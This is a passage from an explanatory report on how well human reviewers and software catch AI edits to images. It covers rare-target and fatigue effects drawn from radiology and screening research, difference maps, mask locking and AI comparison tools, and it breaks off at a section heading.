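Their expertise probably gave them few clues. Scientists run an experiment because they don't know whether the band will get darker or fainter, so either result can look reasonable. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals ask for the original, uncropped images and that reviewers look for biological contradictions, such as a tumour that grew impossibly fast.

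The test was harder than a random sample of AI edits would have been, because the researchers usually needed five to ten attempts for each image and kept only the successful ones. They also tested peer reviewers without forensic training rather than the specialists some journals employ to screen images. Those specialists may do better, particularly if they have the original files. But Luo and colleagues point out that older falsification methods often left visible traces, and an AI edit may not leave the same ones.

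### Knowing what real pictures look like

Reviewers can look for sensible warning signs and still reject real images. In Tan and colleagues' study, non-experts caught 65.4% of the synthetic images but also wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real ones (a d′ of about 0.76). Given that false-alarm rate, they did slightly better than guessing on the two most convincing generators, where their d′ was about 0.3 to 0.4.

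Participants were worst at receipts and similar documents. They caught 71% of the fake ones, but also called 51% of the real ones fake. People who rejected a genuine receipt often mentioned creases, warping or badly aligned text, which are normal on cheap printed paper. Telling them to watch for odd lettering would probably have made them reject more genuine receipts. Tan and colleagues recommend training people to tell ordinary imperfections from AI errors, which requires showing them plenty of real receipts.

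Everyday knowledge sometimes helped. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. The texture and lighting looked fine, but the participant reasoned that nobody would plate burnt food that way. A picture of burnt toast alone would not have contained that clue.

### Does a longer look help?

People who take longer over an image tend to be less accurate. In Tan and colleagues' study, the fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. Hoq and colleagues found a weak correlation in the same direction (−0.12).

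People spend longer on difficult images, so their slower answers can be less accurate even if the extra time helps. Suppose people spend ten seconds on each easy image and get 75% right, and spend a minute on each hard image and get 60% right. With only ten seconds for each hard image, they might get just 52% right, which would mean the extra time helped. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to control how long people see each image, and show the same images to different people for different lengths of time. Neither of these studies did that, so they don't show that reviewers should hurry.

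Some of the change-blindness experiments set the viewing time. Letting people study the original for eight seconds before the flicker began didn't help them find the change any faster. However, this result applies to remembering one picture and comparing it with another, not to judging a single edited photograph.

Extra time is most likely to help when the reviewer hasn't yet looked at the edited region. In Deng's eye-tracking study, failure to look there explained at most 37% of the misses, since people had looked at the edit in the rest. Radiologists in *Eyes Tell the Truth* spent about 8 seconds deciding whether a genuine X-ray was real and looked over 76% of it. When diagnosing one, they spent about 28 seconds and looked over 86%. A longer check might therefore cover more of the image, but the radiologists in the CT study spent about ten minutes on each scan and still missed most of the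 tampering.

The benefit of extra time may also depend on what reviewers can do with it. Groh and colleagues found that people on phones learned faster than people on computers, and suggest that zooming in is easier on a phone. Tan and colleagues' website didn't allow zooming, so reviewers who took an extra minute could only keep looking at the same small picture. That minute would be better spent checking an earlier scan, the uncropped image or the shop's own copy of the receipt.

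## What do fatigue and rare targets do to reviewers?

In most of the experiments on altered images, people judged a few dozen images at most, and often at least half were fake. A working reviewer may check hundreds of images a day and go for weeks without seeing a harmful edit.

Three effects could make a reviewer miss more edits, and people tend to call all of them fatigue. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection over a single session. Tiredness builds up over a long or late shift. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it affects even rested people. Rest might help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't remove the prevalence effect, because harmful edits would still be rare.

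Nearly all the evidence comes from studies using X-rays, suitcases, identity cards and displays of letters or objects, so applying it to AI-edited images requires extrapolating from other kinds of visual search.

### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

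Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment in which 20 young adults searched for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, birds, clothes and other objects. Ten of the participants could not change an answer after giving it, and their results give estimates of d′ and the criterion. The criterion is measured in standard deviations from a neutral position, and higher numbers mean a stricter criterion.

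| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ (estimated) | Criterion (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

When tools were rare, misses tripled while d′ stayed the same. These people could still tell tools from other objects just as well, but they were much less willing to report one. The estimates are rough because each row is based on only about four to seven false alarms.

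*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (here, the spread between people), with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.1. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 and could have been chance. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because they lacked usable data.

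A similar shift could make reviewers of edited images miss many more alterations. The reviewer in the earlier example had a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. If d′ stayed the same and the criterion moved as far as it did between the top and bottom rows of the table, those rates would drop to 30% and 9%. These figures are extrapolated from a search for hammers, but they suggest that hit rates from experiments in which half the images are altered are higher than reviewers would achieve in a real queue.

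Reviewers can barely tell some fakes from real images, so they have little ability to lose. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of deepfake faces and concludes that untrained people often do little better than chance on the high-quality ones. Someone who is guessing would flag fewer images, real or fake, if they required stronger evidence before flagging one.

### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

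Rarity could make people miss a hammer in two ways. They might look at it, feel unsure and, applying the stricter criterion, decide it probably isn't one. Or they might stop searching before they reach it.

A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, while stopping the search earlier should make people faster to answer that a target is absent. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, varied how often targets appeared and found both effects. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to find a target did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that people separately adjust how much evidence they need about each item and how long they search before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that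 people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer, which supports the conclusion that they adjust how long they search.

How much early stopping and the reviewer's criterion each matter seems to depend on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes the early-stopping account for moving displays, and researchers studying how people check faces against identity cards have found no sign of early stopping. A reviewer comparing two photographs of one face has little to search, so the criterion probably matters more there. In a crowded street scene, the reviewer could also stop before reaching the altered sign.

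### Did they see it after all?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected a simpler cause. After hundreds of displays with no tool, people may press "absent" out of habit and notice a tool a moment too late. To test this, they let the other ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools as they became rarer. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%.

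Response times fit this account. In the group that couldn't make corrections, answers leading up to a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than those leading up to a hit. People also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they had missed anything.

Many of the misses were clearly slips, but the experiment doesn't show that slips explain the whole effect. Even after corrections, the miss rate was more than twice as high for rare tools as for common ones. Fleck and Mitroff treat this as no effect because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but a sample of ten people who each saw 20 rare tools is too small to rule out an effect.

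Wolfe's group also tried slowing people down by penalising overly fast answers, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that keeping track of time had given people a second task, and that the delay may have been too short to break the habit.

Slips are also less likely to explain misses in slow, careful work. Participants in this experiment took less than three seconds per display, whereas Fleck and Mitroff put the usual time for reading an X-ray at 30 to 90 seconds. They therefore expected rarity to matter little in radiology, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But that study measured how well the radiologists could separate healthy from diseased cases, which a shift in criterion leaves unchanged. A 2008 reanalysis by the same researchers found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had moved with prevalence, as expected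 if their criterion had shifted.

### Tests with professionals

The best test of radiologists took place in a working hospital. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists over nine months. The cases arrived so slowly that they raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as an added case. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

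The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later study session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the study session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

Rarity may not account for the whole difference. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the study session. If d′ had stayed the same, a difference of that size in false alarms would have gone with a rise in misses from 12% to only about 17%. The rest of the increase could come from radiologists stopping their search earlier, from other differences between a clinic and a test, or from chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't run both halves of the study under the same conditions. Lower motivation in the clinic is unlikely to explain the increase, because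 radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patient is real.

Airport screeners behave similarly. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes newly trained screeners who searched five sets of bags, with banned objects common only in the fourth. They detected a larger share of the objects in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

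Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested something closer to paired review. In their first experiment, 54 members of the public and 24 people with professional experience of checking identity cards each judged 100 pairs of photographs, deciding whether a face and the identity card beside it showed the same person. People accepted more of the fake cards when only 10% were fake than when half were, mainly because their criterion shifted toward accepting cards. The professionals showed the same pattern as the public. Seeing both pictures therefore doesn't protect against the effect, although these people were comparing two different photographs of a face rather than looking for an edit.

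Results from an online game suggest that people also tend to miss a rare kind of target when other kinds are common. Players of *Airport Scanner* looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. If the pattern holds for edited images, a reviewer who regularly catches smoothed skin could still often miss altered price tags because they are rare.

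Rarity doesn't always lead to more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect, even in novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

### What feedback does

Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger shift in criterion in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right than in experiments without feedback. People who are repeatedly told they were right to answer "nothing there" soon learn not to expect anything.

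Without feedback, the effect of rarity can disappear. This happened when people looked for road hazards and when novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. The effect can even reverse when people sort items one by one along a sliding scale. As clear examples become rare, people start to count borderline ones. A reviewer deciding whether edits are harmful could similarly start to flag slight retouching that would have passed when worse edits were common.

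Reviewers of AI-edited images probably seldom find out what they missed, so laboratory experiments that give feedback may exaggerate how far their criterion would shift. But misses still tripled in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, where participants got no feedback. Participants had been told in advance how rare the tools would be, and reviewers usually have a fair idea of how rare harmful changes are.

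### Does detection fall during a session?

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers spend two hours watching a clock hand that moved one step at a time but occasionally jumped two. They also got worse at noticing the double steps after about half an hour, and Mackworth recommended shifts of no more than 30 minutes for such work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces today's rules on breaks to this research. Guidance for British cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for baggage screening call for one every 20 to 30 minutes.

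Someone watching a clock hand for jumps can miss one through a moment's inattention, because each jump is over in an instant. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an image in a screening task stays in view until the person chooses to move on.

A trial in breast screening tested a way to reduce the effect of any decline in performance during a session. In England, two experts read each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. If both read less accurately towards the end, the same women get two poorer readings. In randomly chosen batches, the trial had one expert read forwards and the other backwards. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, predicted that this would increase the number of cancers found. The trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 centres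 between December 2012 and November 2014, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. The results, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016, showed that reversing the order had no effect on cancer detection.

This alone didn't rule out a decline in longer sessions, because a typical batch of 35 women would take only about 40 minutes at the average of 69 seconds each. But many experts read several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's records to follow 360 of them for up to 200 women after their last break of at least 20 minutes. They found no significant fall in cancer detection. Over the same stretch, the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

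The English study found no significant fall in detection, but detection may still have fallen slightly. Its best estimate was that the odds of detecting cancer dropped by 0.2% for every five extra women, or about 8% over 200 women, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists found a significant decline of about 5% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for the first 100 is about 4%, so the two estimates are close even though only the Norwegian decline was significant.

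In Norway, false alarms also fell by 19% over those 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries became stricter, rather than less attentive, as they went on. The English records showed no matching change in d′. So a long session may affect mammogram readers much as rare targets do.

Reviewing edited images resembles reading mammograms more than watching radar, because the picture stays still and the reviewer can usually set the pace. But these mammogram readers each read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and knew that a mistake could be fatal. A content moderator with a quota might tire of the work sooner.

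### Long and late shifts

Evidence that accuracy falls is stronger for long shifts than for long sessions. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours, covering 8,062 images. On a second reading, 2% of their reports from the last two hours of a shift had major discrepancies, meaning ones that could have affected the patient, compared with 1% of their earlier reports. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, later in a shift and when radiologists had more cases to read.

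Neither study assigned people to shifts at random. Cases that arrive late at night may be more urgent or complicated, and a busy day leaves less time for each case. Tiredness is still a reasonable explanation for part of the increase. The rise from 1% to 2% of reports is small compared with the difference between missing 12% and 30% of cancers, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

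### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is a button that lets reviewers go back to the previous image. Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest it would help most where reviewers approve images every few seconds, because slips are most likely there.

Wolfe's group tried several other remedies in 2007, including forced delays and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was a burst of displays in which targets were common and people received feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this remedy also raised false alarms.

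In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got the benefit without the extra false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either together in the middle or scattered throughout. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment indicated that the added displays work by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback alone.

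However, when students looked for both T and O but all the extra displays contained a T, they found more of the rare Ts and no more of the Os. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed why. Students found 76% of the real targets with extra displays and 68% without them. With the extra displays, they looked sooner at letters resembling the target they had met most often, but they didn't search more thoroughly. In displays without a target, they looked at about 17 of the 24 letters either way. A burst of altered faces might therefore not help reviewers find altered road signs, so a review team would need practice edits of every kind it worries about.

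The method also takes a lot of practice material. In the scattered version, one display in six was an extra, and the number of targets tripled. Real queues would probably need a far lower rate, and the benefit might not hold at that rate. Weatherford and colleagues also report that bursts, warnings and extra time to reconsider had all failed in earlier work on matching faces to identity cards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image. Seeded edits, which are known alterations placed in the queue, can still help measure what reviewers miss.

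Several attempts to reduce the extra misses that rarity causes haven't worked. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which people saw which parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at, or searched one half at a time, and neither method reduced those misses. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but didn't shrink the gap between common and rare targets. Studies disagree about whether a second reader shrinks it.

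*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that falsely telling people they have missed targets reduces the effect, as does greater intrinsic motivation. But in a mock mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. Lying to a review team would also stop working as soon as someone noticed.

The case for compulsory breaks is weaker than one would expect from the rules that require them. Breaks usually reduce the decline in performance on laboratory tasks like Mackworth's, but the mammogram readers, who chose their own breaks, showed no significant decline. After a break they recalled more women and took longer over each case, and the change was larger after a night away than after 20 minutes. A break seems to make readers more suspicious again, which could help if they have become too reluctant to recall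 women, though with more false alarms.

The one relevant airport study gives little support for rotating staff to other duties every 20 minutes or so. Some X-ray screeners worked the usual 20 minutes at a time, while others could work for up to 60 and stop when they wanted. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. But screeners did get worse over time when the bags came quickly, so slowing the queue might protect reviewers from fatigue better than shortening their sessions.

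## Does highlighting the differences from the original solve the problem?

Highlighting the differences can make a change much easier to find, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the change does harm. Highlighting works much better when the editor leaves most of the picture exactly as it was, because software can then point to the part that changed. Many AI editors redraw the whole picture, so a simple difference map marks harmless specks all over it.

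### Five ways to show two pictures

The most familiar display puts the original and edited images side by side. The reviewer looks at one part of the original, remembers it, and finds the same part in the edited version.

A slider lays one picture over the other, with a seam that the reviewer can drag. *Detection of artifacts in clean and corrupted video pairs* notes that this suits close inspection of a particular region. Kaleidoscope's *Image Comparison Views*, a help page for a file-comparison program, recommends it for changes that affect every pixel, such as colour adjustments. The reviewer can still miss a small object if they never drag the seam across it.

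A transparent overlay blends the original and edited images. An object that has moved appears as two faint copies, but slightly lightened skin takes on a shade halfway between the two versions, so the change doesn't stand out.

Direct alternation shows the original and edited images in the same place, one after the other, with no blank between them. The unchanged parts look still, and the changed part flashes or jumps. That restores the motion signal that draws the eye, which is why people in the flicker experiments found the change in less than a second once the researchers removed the grey fields between the images.

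With a difference map, software does the comparison and marks the result on the picture.

In *Spotting the difference between pairs of nearly identical Perlin images*, Poom and Fällmar (2022) tested several of these displays on 30 people. Each pair of images showed the same cloudy grey texture, a little like a medical scan, but one image also contained a faint blob about two centimetres wide. Nobody could have spotted the blob from that image alone. People had 30 seconds to find it and then clicked on its location.

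| Display | Blob missed or wrongly located | No difference reported within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct alternation | 0.3% | 0% |
| Alternation with a blank of 0.2 seconds | 19% | 2.4% |
| Side by side | 23% | 7% |
| One above the other | 43% | 6% |

The 0.3% is three misses in 900 trials. People always did direct alternation last, so they had had some practice, but practice is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Stacking the pictures vertically worked surprisingly badly, with 12 of the 30 people doing significantly worse than with the side-by-side display and none doing significantly better. Some of the errors may have been imprecise clicks by people who had seen the blob.

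The two pictures in each pair were identical except for the blob, so only the blob flashed. Reviewers of AI edits will rarely compare images that differ in only one place.

The pictures also have to line up. If the edited version has shifted by a single pixel, every edge jumps at each swap, and the real change no longer stands out. An AI editor can cause this by cropping or resizing its output. *ConserveEdit* (2026), which studies ways to limit unwanted changes, uses a simulated editor that shifts the whole frame by one or two pixels in a fifth of its edits.

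Software can usually undo a shift or a change of scale by matching points in the two pictures. Medical software also bends one scan to fit the other, because patients move between scans. Bending a photograph this way could hide an edit, for example by restoring a narrowed waist to its original width.

### How software makes a difference map

A basic difference map takes four steps:

1. The software aligns the two pictures, so that each pixel of the original has a partner in the edited version.
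2. It measures the colour difference between the two pixels in each pair. A common method describes each colour by its lightness (L), its position between green and red (a), and its position between blue and yellow (b). The difference is the straight-line distance between the two colours: √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²).
3. It marks every pixel whose difference exceeds a threshold.
4. It joins neighbouring marked pixels into regions and usually discards the smallest regions as noise.

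The third and fourth steps can both erase an important change. For example, an editor might turn a 3 into an 8 in a one-million-pixel photograph of a faded receipt, adding 40 pixels of pale ink. The new ink has a colour of (79, 1, 6) where the paper had (85, 1, 6), a difference of 6. The editor might also alter the rest of the picture slightly, so that 1% of all pixels differ by more than 5.

With a threshold of 10, the map is clean but doesn't show the altered digit. With a threshold of 5, the digit appears, along with about 10,000 other pixels, most of them isolated specks. If the software then discards regions smaller than 50 pixels, it removes the digit along with the specks. A digit in crisp black ink would easily pass the threshold, but the size rule would still remove it. An average over the whole picture is even less useful, since the digit adds only 0.00024 to the average.

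These rules can hide important changes that are small or faint. A review tool could instead use a lower threshold and no minimum size wherever it detects lettering or a face, though this would produce more specks in those places.

### Why AI editors defeat a plain comparison

Many editors, including the widely used latent diffusion models, work on a compressed version of the photograph. A network called an autoencoder compresses the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, the editor changes that grid, and the autoencoder turns it back into a picture. Compression loses some fine detail, so the autoencoder has to fill it in across the whole picture, including areas the user didn't want to change.

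Nebioglu and colleagues showed that this round trip alone causes nearly all of the background noise. Passing real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, without editing them, reproduced 97% of the shift in the balance of fine and coarse detail that they had measured in the backgrounds of edited pictures. In one example, an edit to a person's nose also distorted the area around the eye. Pictures with more fine detail had larger errors (a correlation of 0.94), so the noise is probably strong around small print, where an altered digit would be.

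Other designs have related problems. Some editing models build a picture from a fixed set of codes, and *Prompt-Guided Image Editing with Masked Logit Nudging in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that rounding to the nearest code leaves small but perceptible deviations. *PixelDiT* (2025) presents a model that works directly on pixels. Over 281 edits, its mean squared error outside the edited area was a sixth of that of FLUX, a latent diffusion model. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, its typical error was about 4% of the full range, compared with about 10% for FLUX. An error of that size would still put specks on a difference map.

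Noise from commercial editors can be as strong as the faded digit on the receipt, which differs from the paper by about 17 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Average scores in *PICABench* (2025) correspond to typical errors outside the edited region of about 19 steps for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 24 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. These figures probably overstate the unwanted changes, because the benchmark includes edits meant to change the whole scene. A few large errors can also raise such averages.

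Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this more cleanly in *Beyond Plausibility*, using 1,740 editing tasks they made from charts, slides, web pages and drawings. They changed each graphic's source code, so they knew exactly which pixels a correct edit should alter. For the remaining pixels, they calculated the share that stayed close to the original colour at each of four thresholds (a colour difference of 2, 5, 10 and 20), then averaged the four shares. GPT-Image-2 scored 84.5%.

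The share within 2 can't be higher than the average of all four, so a difference map with a threshold of 2 would have marked at least 15.5% of the area that should have stayed the same. An older editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, scored better, at 91.6%, but it also carried out far less of what the instructions asked for, and an editor that changed nothing would score 100%.

Repeated editing adds to the noise. According to *Déjà-VAE* (2026), a few dozen round trips through an autoencoder visibly damage a picture even if nobody edits it. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes a less obvious drift, in which each version looks realistic but the supposedly unedited areas gradually take on textures the model tends to produce. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before could approve every step and still end up with an image far from the original photograph. In *ConserveEdit*'s simulations, checking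 each edit against the latest version instead of the source let more edits through, but the drift grew with every call to the editor.

### Comparing content instead of pixels

Software can ignore pixel noise by comparing what the pictures show. One method uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, and measures the distance between the two lists. Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2025) describe this in *What Changed?* as the usual way to check whether an editor preserved the background. In their tests, a popular version had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings. But the method produces one number for the whole picture, so a reviewer can't use it to find where the change is, and changing a single digit in the picture would probably barely affect the result.

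It makes more sense to check lettering by having software read the text in both pictures and compare the words. As long as the software can read the text, it can catch a change from 13.00 to 18.00 however pale the ink is. A program can also list the objects in each picture and report that a stop sign is missing. Neither method would have caught the change to Rhiannon Morgan's skin, because her face is present in both versions.

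An AI model that can read images could cover more kinds of change by describing the differences in words, but early attempts did poorly. In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had people list every difference in 783 edits, an average of six per edit. The best models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, found 12% of those differences. About 60% of the differences they listed matched nothing on the human lists. Some of these may have been real changes that people overlooked, but Yosef and colleagues treat them as inventions.

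Newer models do better, at least on an easier task. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models with 1,756 questions about 1,543 pairs of pictures. The models had to choose the true difference from four options, one of which was always "no difference". Moonshot's Kimi K3 correctly identified 82.8% of changes to the overall colour, brightness, noise or texture, while xAI's Grok 4.3 identified only 40.7%. Grok recognised just 15.3% of the texture changes, a category that includes smoothed skin. Three smaller open models usually chose "no difference".

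In this test the right answer was already on the page, and a model that has to write its own list doesn't have that help. Every pair also contained a real change, so the scores don't show how often the models would report a difference between identical pictures.

A list is also hard to use if its wording varies. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model compare several edited versions of one photograph with the original. The model listed the requested changes that were missing and the changes nobody had requested, but it often listed one flaw twice in different words or split one change into several. So they had a second model merge the lists into a single checklist, and the first model then answered yes or no to each item for each version.

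Chen and colleagues used the results to train an editor, which reduced the pixel change outside the target by 8.4%. A review team could use the same checklist method, though it can't catch a change missing from all the original lists.

### Checking each difference against the request

DICE, Baraldi and colleagues' system, first finds the differences between the original and edited pictures, then separately checks whether the user asked for each one. The first part receives both pictures but not the request, so that it doesn't search only for the expected change. It draws a box around each difference, labels the object, and marks it as added, removed or altered. The second part receives the request and the box, and outputs a yes or no on whether the change fits the request, with a reason.

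Both parts use an AI model called Idefics3. The researchers first trained the difference finder on 118,000 pairs of similar real photographs, then on 97,000 pairs in which inpainting had added, removed or altered objects. During the second stage they compressed some pictures at random, because the model had begun to rely on traces left by the inpainting software. They trained the other part on only 116 edits that they had labelled by hand.

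The test used 800 edited pictures from a public collection. When people had already marked the differences, DICE's second part correctly judged whether a change fitted the request 85.4% of the time. Finding the differences was much harder. DICE's average precision was 40.1 out of 100 for boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, and 26.0 when it also had to judge correctly whether the change fitted the request. Average precision is higher when a system finds many true differences with few false ones, so 40.1 doesn't mean that DICE found 40% of them. On a stricter version of the score, DICE got 36.8 for large objects but only 13.5 for medium-sized ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch small edits.

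DICE did better at comparing whole editing systems. Its ranking of five editors matched that of ten human raters for correct edits and nearly matched it for unwanted changes. Errors on individual pictures can cancel out in a ranking, but a reviewer has to decide about one picture at a time. DICE found no change in 44% of the pictures from one editor, InstructPix2Pix, whereas only 22% were unchanged judging by the human ratings, so it seems to have missed the edit in many of them.

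Even a perfect version would still approve a harmful edit that someone had requested.

### Locking everything outside a mask

A stricter approach stops the editor from changing anything outside an approved region. Before the edit, someone draws or approves a mask. The editor then produces its picture, and the software builds the final version from two sources:

final picture = mask × edited picture + (1 − mask) × original

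The mask is 1 inside the approved region and 0 outside it, so every outside pixel comes from the original. The software saves the result in a format that keeps exact pixel values, since ordinary JPEG compression would alter them. A separate program can compare every outside pixel with the original and reject the picture if even one differs. The program needs no threshold, so it detects a changed digit whether the digit is pale or black. Nebioglu and colleagues describe this kind of pixel copying as a single step and note that common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, already offer something close to it.

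The check guarantees that nothing outside the mask has changed. If someone only wanted to rearrange the newsletter's photographs, as Tech Times UK reported, the approved mask would have been empty, and any change to Morgan's skin would have failed the check. The software would have to run the check before resizing the photograph for the page, or resize the original in the same way before comparing the two.

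The check guarantees nothing about the area inside the mask, so the reviewer still has to look there for errors such as a face that changed along with the jacket or a wrong number on a redrawn sign. If the mask covers most of the picture, the reviewer has to inspect most of the picture, so someone also has to check that the mask isn't larger than the request needs. New content inside the mask can also change the meaning of the rest of the picture, for example when an editor puts a knife in a person's hand.

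Exact locking can look wrong, too. If the mask covers only a lamp and the edit removes it, the lamp's glow stays on the wall. *PromptPack* (2026) deals with harsh edges by dividing the picture into the object to modify, a surrounding band 50 pixels wide where changes are allowed, and the rest, which should stay unchanged. The band makes the edit look more natural but gives the reviewer more to check. For a square object 200 pixels across, it adds nearly 50,000 pixels to the object's 40,000.

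Locking helps reviewers who have both pictures, but it also removes the slight changes elsewhere in the image that help people recognise an edit when they see only the result.

### How much do comparison aids help people?

Radiology has the best evidence, because radiologists routinely compare a new scan with an old one. Onoue, Yakami and colleagues tested a medical version of the difference map in *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases* (2021). Their software warped each patient's earlier CT scan to fit the later one, subtracted it, and displayed what remained. Eighteen radiologists looked for cancer that had spread to the bones in 100 patients, half of whom had it. Each radiologist read every case twice, once with the subtraction images and once without, at least 30 days apart. They had both CT scans each time, so the study measured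 what the map added to comparing the scans unaided.

| Average result | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found, of 160 | 33.9% | 46.1% |
| False alarms per patient | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Patients with cancer identified | 65.4% | 73.2% |
| Patients without cancer cleared | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Reading time per patient | 247 seconds | 248 seconds |

With the aid, the radiologists found about a third more tumours in the same time, but their false alarms nearly doubled. At the patient level, their average rates give a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguished patients with cancer from those without) of about 2.1 with or without the aid, so much of the gain could have come from a greater readiness to report cancer. There is better evidence that the aid helped them detect individual tumours. A score that accounts for the location of each mark and the radiologist's confidence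 rose from 0.658 to 0.710, and 15 of the 18 radiologists improved.

Even with the map, the radiologists missed more than half of the tumours. For one type that hardly changes the appearance of the bone, they found 2.4% of tumours without the map and 12.0% with it, so they still missed nearly nine in ten.

Smaller studies suggest that subtraction can also save time. In *The Efficacy of CT Temporal Subtraction Images for Fibrodysplasia Ossificans Progressiva*, a study of a disease that makes bone grow in soft tissue, reading times fell, while detection and false alarms both tended to rise. *Brain Tumour Temporal Monitoring of Interval Change Using Digital Image Subtraction Technique* reports that reading time fell from 2.16 minutes to 0.77, but the study had only five patients.

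No published experiment appears to have measured whether any of these displays helps people find harmful changes in AI-edited photographs. Deng showed participants single pictures. Yosef and colleagues gave people the original and edited pictures with a computer-written description of the main change, but had no comparison group that went without the description. *PromptPack* asked people which of two edits they preferred, not whether they could find harmful changes.

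An experiment could fill this gap by showing the same AI edits in each display, with a different group of people for each. It could also include pairs with only harmless differences, to count false alarms. The results would probably be closer to those of Onoue and colleagues than to the 0.3% that Poom and Fällmar found with direct alternation, because an original and an AI edit, like two scans of a patient, differ in many ways that don't matter. For edits with locked pixels, alternation might come much closer to that 0.3%, at least for changes that people can see when they look directly at them.

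## Can AI checkers cover what people miss?

AI checkers catch some edits that people miss, but the checkers do worst on small, plausible changes, which people also find hard to spot. A reviewer who sees that the software has found nothing may also search less thoroughly than one working alone.

A detector estimates whether a picture contains AI-made content, and a localizer marks where that content is. Both usually need only the edited picture, so they can help a reviewer without the original to make a difference map. A detector is useful to an insurer or a newsroom that doesn't know where a photograph came from. But a reviewer whose queue contains only AI-edited pictures needs a localizer, or a model that can compare each edit with its original.

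### What the software looks for

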